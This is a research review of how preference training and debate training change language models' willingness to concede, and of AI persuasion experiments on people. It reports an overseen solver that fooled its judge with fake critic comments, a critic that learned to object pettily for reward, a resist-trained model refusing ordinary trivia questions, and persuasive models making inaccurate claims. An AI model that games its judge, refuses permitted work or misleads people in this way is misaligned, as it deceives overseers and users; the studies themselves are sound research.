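Two replies to the same message follow the same conversation, so comparing their scores shows how a different reply would have changed the outcome. If a separate model confirms that the two replies disagree, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer in a preference pair and the other becomes the rejected one. For example, one question asks which singer recorded three James Bond themes, and the correct answer is Shirley Bassey. The pair favours holding out if the listener started with Bassey and the persuader argues for Paul McCartney, and it favours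 conceding if their positions are reversed.

Pairs that favour resistance are more common, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some to balance the two kinds. They then ran SFT on the preferred replies and DPO on the pairs. The scores depend only on whether the final answers are right, not on the reasoning, so an emotional appeal for Bassey counts as good persuasion and a careful but mistaken case for McCartney counts as bad.

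### What balanced training changed

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three released assistants: Mistral 7B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. For comparison, they also trained versions on only one kind of pair. The other speaker argued against a right answer in half of the test conversations and against a wrong one in the rest. The table averages the published results over the three models.

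| Additional training | Kept a right answer (%) | Accepted a correction (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.6 | 62.1 | 48.9 |
| Accepting only | 30.1 | 62.1 | 46.1 |
| Resisting only | 56.7 | 18.5 | 37.6 |
| Balanced | 65.0 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

Balanced training, which uses both accepting and resisting pairs, raised overall accuracy from 48.87% to 63.88%. The starting figure was below the 50% that a model would score by always conceding or by never conceding. Almost all of the gain came from keeping right answers more often. The models accepted corrections about as often as before, whereas models trained only on resisting pairs accepted fewer than one in five. The accepting pairs therefore mainly prevented this drop in accepted corrections.

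In some runs, resist-only training also led the 70-billion-parameter model to refuse questions, which cut its average accuracy on ordinary trivia from 73% to 44%.

Before either kind of training, the same model's accuracy fell by 33 points when a user replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Balanced training removed the drop. Accept-only training reduced it to 9.5 points, although it made the model much easier to mislead with arguments. A model can evidently become more open to arguments while becoming less responsive to challenges that give no reasons.

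To find out how a trained model decides whether to switch answers, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict the decisions of the balanced 8-billion-parameter Llama. They could predict 96% of them from the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the rival answer. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. So the model chooses the answer it gives the higher probability, which works well as long as that answer is usually right. The prediction included no measure of argument quality, so it can't show whether a valid proof would make the model give up a wrong answer with a very high probability.

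Balanced training also made debate teams less sensitive to speaking order. Both models answer separately before the discussion, so the model that speaks first is the first to respond to its partner's answer and the first that can be swayed by it. When Llama's 70-billion-parameter model debated the 8-billion-parameter one, accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the larger model started. After balanced training of the larger model alone, the gap was 2.1 points, and the team's average accuracy over both orders rose from 71.7% to about 74%. On commonsense questions, which the training did not cover, the gap shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8. Because the partner was the same before and after training, these results are much better evidence that training affects deliberation than the conformity of finished models from different companies is.

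### Varying the amount of resistance training

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, tested what happens as this kind of training continues. A simulated user argued with a model for three turns, either against a right answer or for correcting a wrong one. GPT-4o mini wrote the preferred replies for training, which refuted misleading arguments and acknowledged correct ones. Tan and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the refutations alone or on a nearly even mixture of both, using between a fifth and all of the data. The table shows the results on difficult knowledge questions.

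| Share of the data used | Refutations only: wrong answers corrected (%) | Refutations only: right answers given up (%) | Mixture: wrong answers corrected (%) | Mixture: right answers given up (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 98.7 | 96.7 |
| 20% | 92.3 | 72.1 | 96.5 | 84.3 |
| 40% | 50.2 | 24.2 | 94.2 | 80.0 |
| 60% | 27.6 | 11.5 | 91.5 | 74.0 |
| 80% | 21.0 | 9.5 | 91.0 | 74.5 |
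| 100% | 14.4 | 6.6 | 89.4 | 73.5 |

As the model was trained on more refutations, it became steadily less likely to change its answers. Most of the benefit came from the first 60% of the data. Training on the rest made the model keep right answers 5 points more often, but correct wrong ones 13 points less often.

If the model's judgement improved, the odds of correcting a wrong answer would rise relative to the odds of giving up a right one. The ratio of the first to the second was 2.7 before training. With a fifth of the data, it rose to 4.6 for refutations and 5.2 for the mixture, but with all of the data it fell to 2.4 and 3.0. Small errors can change these ratios a lot when nearly every answer flips. Still, the ratios suggest that most of the later training made the model concede less often in general, without making it better at choosing when to concede.

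The mixture worked far better on questions about safety, where the model had originally given up 94% of its right answers. After training on all of the data, it gave up 14% and still accepted 70% of corrections, about as many as before. The wrong options in these questions are harmful, so a model can often identify the right side from the options alone, which is seldom possible with questions about chemistry or law.

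Tan and colleagues also compared reasoned arguments with plain repetition of the claimed answer. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a logical argument raised the share of wrong answers they corrected from 78% to 85% and the share of right answers they gave up from 32% to 40%. Reasoning therefore helped false claims about as much as true ones, as Kim and Khashabi also found. Reasoning did not persuade the smaller open models more often than repetition did.

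### Rewarding the answer after a debate

Reinforcement learning can reward good decisions in a debate without anyone writing example replies. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions to a mathematics problem and chose two with different answers, usually the most common and second most common. The model read both solutions in random order and answered again. The first and second attempts each earned a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

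They explain the purpose of this training with a simple model of belief. Let $p_t$ be the probability that an agent gives the right answer after round $t$ of a debate. If its peers are on average as accurate as it is, then the expected value after a round is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t]=p_{t-1}+\frac{\delta}{n+C}.$$

Here $n$ is the weight of the agent's existing beliefs, and $C$ is the weight of what the round adds through the agent's peers' answers and its own critique of their reasoning. The critique's advantage, $\delta$, is positive if the critique favours the right answer more than the agent's existing beliefs did, and training is supposed to make it positive. When $\delta$ is zero, agents may change their answers often but become no more accurate on average, which is roughly what happened when GPT-4o agents read each other's reasoning in the group experiments.

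Accuracy improved more after models exchanged solutions if they had been trained with self-debate rather than ordinary RLVR. Five copies of a model answered each problem and exchanged solutions once, and their majority votes before and after the exchange were compared. After ordinary RLVR on the base version of Qwen3 8B, the vote's accuracy fell by 0.6 points following the exchange, while after self-debate training it rose by 4.9 points. Self-debate training also increased the gain in two smaller models, from 0.1 to 3.5 points and from 0.8 to 1.7. Both training methods used the same base models and problems, but self-debate training gives the model extra attempts at each problem. The gains also include any benefit from simply trying again after the first vote.

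Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that agents will discuss anything. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents in a similar training scheme stopped responding to each other's reasoning and gave only a final answer. To counter this, the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". An agent could earn that reward by sounding engaged, even if its peers' reasoning did not affect its answer.

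### Learning to win debates

The methods so far train a model at least partly as a listener, but other researchers train it to win debates. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael had two copies of a Llama 3 8B model debate questions about a short story. Each copy had to defend an assigned answer, and only one of the two answers was right. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

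The researchers first ran SFT on existing debates. At each turn of a new debate, they then sampled two speeches for the same side, continued the debate from each, and used the judge's final confidence in that side as the reward. Ordinary DPO records only which speech did better. Their version also uses the size of the difference, by training the model towards a preference probability of

$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\big(\gamma\,[r(y_0)-r(y_1)]\big),$$

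where $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two speeches, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ sets how strongly a difference in reward counts. A speech that barely beats its rival therefore changes the model less than one that wins easily.

The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the SFT version and quoted 96% more words from the story. The judge also picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often, although training did not reward the debaters for improving the judge's accuracy.

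Arnesen and colleagues trained another model to persuade the same judge without an opponent. It also became more convincing, persuading the judge about half the time, up from 36%. But it used fewer quotations, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech was already in its first. The judge became no more accurate. Across checkpoints, the model's success with this judge had a correlation of only 0.51 with its success with another judge, compared with 0.98 for the debaters, so it had probably learned the first judge's weaknesses.

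The opponent seems to have helped by presenting better evidence, which made weak evidence easier to recognize. The debaters had learned to present a case, but there is little sign that their rebuttals helped the judge. The judge was right 77% of the time in full debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both sides by models that had not seen each other's arguments. One-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, worked as well as two-turn ones.

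Training a model to persuade one language model can also make it better at persuading others. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* reports that reinforcement learning against a single Llama model made a 3-billion-parameter model more persuasive to Mistral and Qwen models as well.

### Persuading people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on people. In three studies, 19 models tried to move 76,977 UK adults towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which typically lasted nine minutes. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

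| Change | Effect on opinion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT on persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| A reward model selects each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The first two rows come from Llama models that already had general conversational training, so they show what persuasion training adds to a chat model, not to a base model. SFT's effect on opinion was too small to distinguish from zero. The second row is best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates at least 12 replies at each turn and a reward model selects the one it predicts will be most persuasive. This method helped commercial models less (+0.63 points on average), perhaps because their replies vary less.

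A tenfold increase in pretraining computation was also associated with a gain of 1.59 points overall, and of 1.83 points among models that the researchers had given identical conversational training. The gap between the two GPT-4o versions was about twice as large. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in scale, so they attribute the gap to OpenAI's post-training. As with OpenAI's later sycophancy episode, outsiders can't tell which part of the update caused the gap, or whether the newer version had more training or only different training.

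Persuasive models changed people's opinions mostly by making many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This is apparently because models run out of good evidence when pushed to produce more. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling the largest Llama model to invent information made its claims less accurate without making it more persuasive.

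In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues followed one model through several stages of persuasion training. They started from a Llama 3.1 8B assistant that other developers had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text, so they trained it on conspiracy websites. They then ran SFT on persuasive arguments, followed by IPO, a relative of DPO, on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments. In all, 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, and each person saw texts from a single source.

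| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---:|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after persuasive SFT | 0.178 |
| Llama after IPO | 0.185 |

Persuasive SFT raised the change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178, and IPO added no detectable gain. IPO may still have had an effect. A rough 95% interval for its contribution, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from −0.05 to +0.06, and the upper end is almost four fifths of the gain from SFT. IPO also had little chance to add much, because it reused the SFT data, ran for three passes instead of ten, and had a learning rate at least ten times lower. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about preference training in general.

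SFT helped in this study but not in the UK one, perhaps because the two studies used different baselines. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their SFT models with working chat models. Dalmiere and colleagues compared theirs with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy pages, so some of the gain may come from restoring its ability to write a normal argument. They did not test the model before its conspiracy training. The result for GPT-4 is surprising because a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved participants in the UK study by 6.1 points, so the American study may have been poor at detecting ordinary persuasion.

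### A critic that stopped conceding

Experiments on people measure how well a model persuades, but not whether its training also changes its willingness to be persuaded. The best evidence on this comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained one model as both solver and critic. The solver answers a mathematics problem, and the critic comments on the solution. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the answer is right. If a fraction $r$ of the votes favours the solver, the solver earns $r$ and the critic earns $1-r$.

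The critic made the training more reliable. Without it, the solver learned to fool the judge, and late in training nearly all of its solutions contained text made to look like comments from the judge or a critic. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak instead of declining.

But the critic also stopped conceding. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, and it had taken to objecting to skipped steps and to ambiguities in the wording of the problem. The solver had meanwhile become more accurate, so an honest critic would have conceded *more* often. The reward explains the change. A critic that confirms a solution can expect almost nothing, while even a petty objection may win a vote or two. (Kenton and colleagues observed this by reading transcripts and give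 no rates.)

The model could still recognise a correct solution. In a separate experiment that rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. Skill in arguing and willingness to be persuaded are therefore separate outcomes of training, and a reward for winning can improve the first while suppressing the second. A model that argues well may still resist good arguments, and only a test that gives it good reasons to concede would reveal this.
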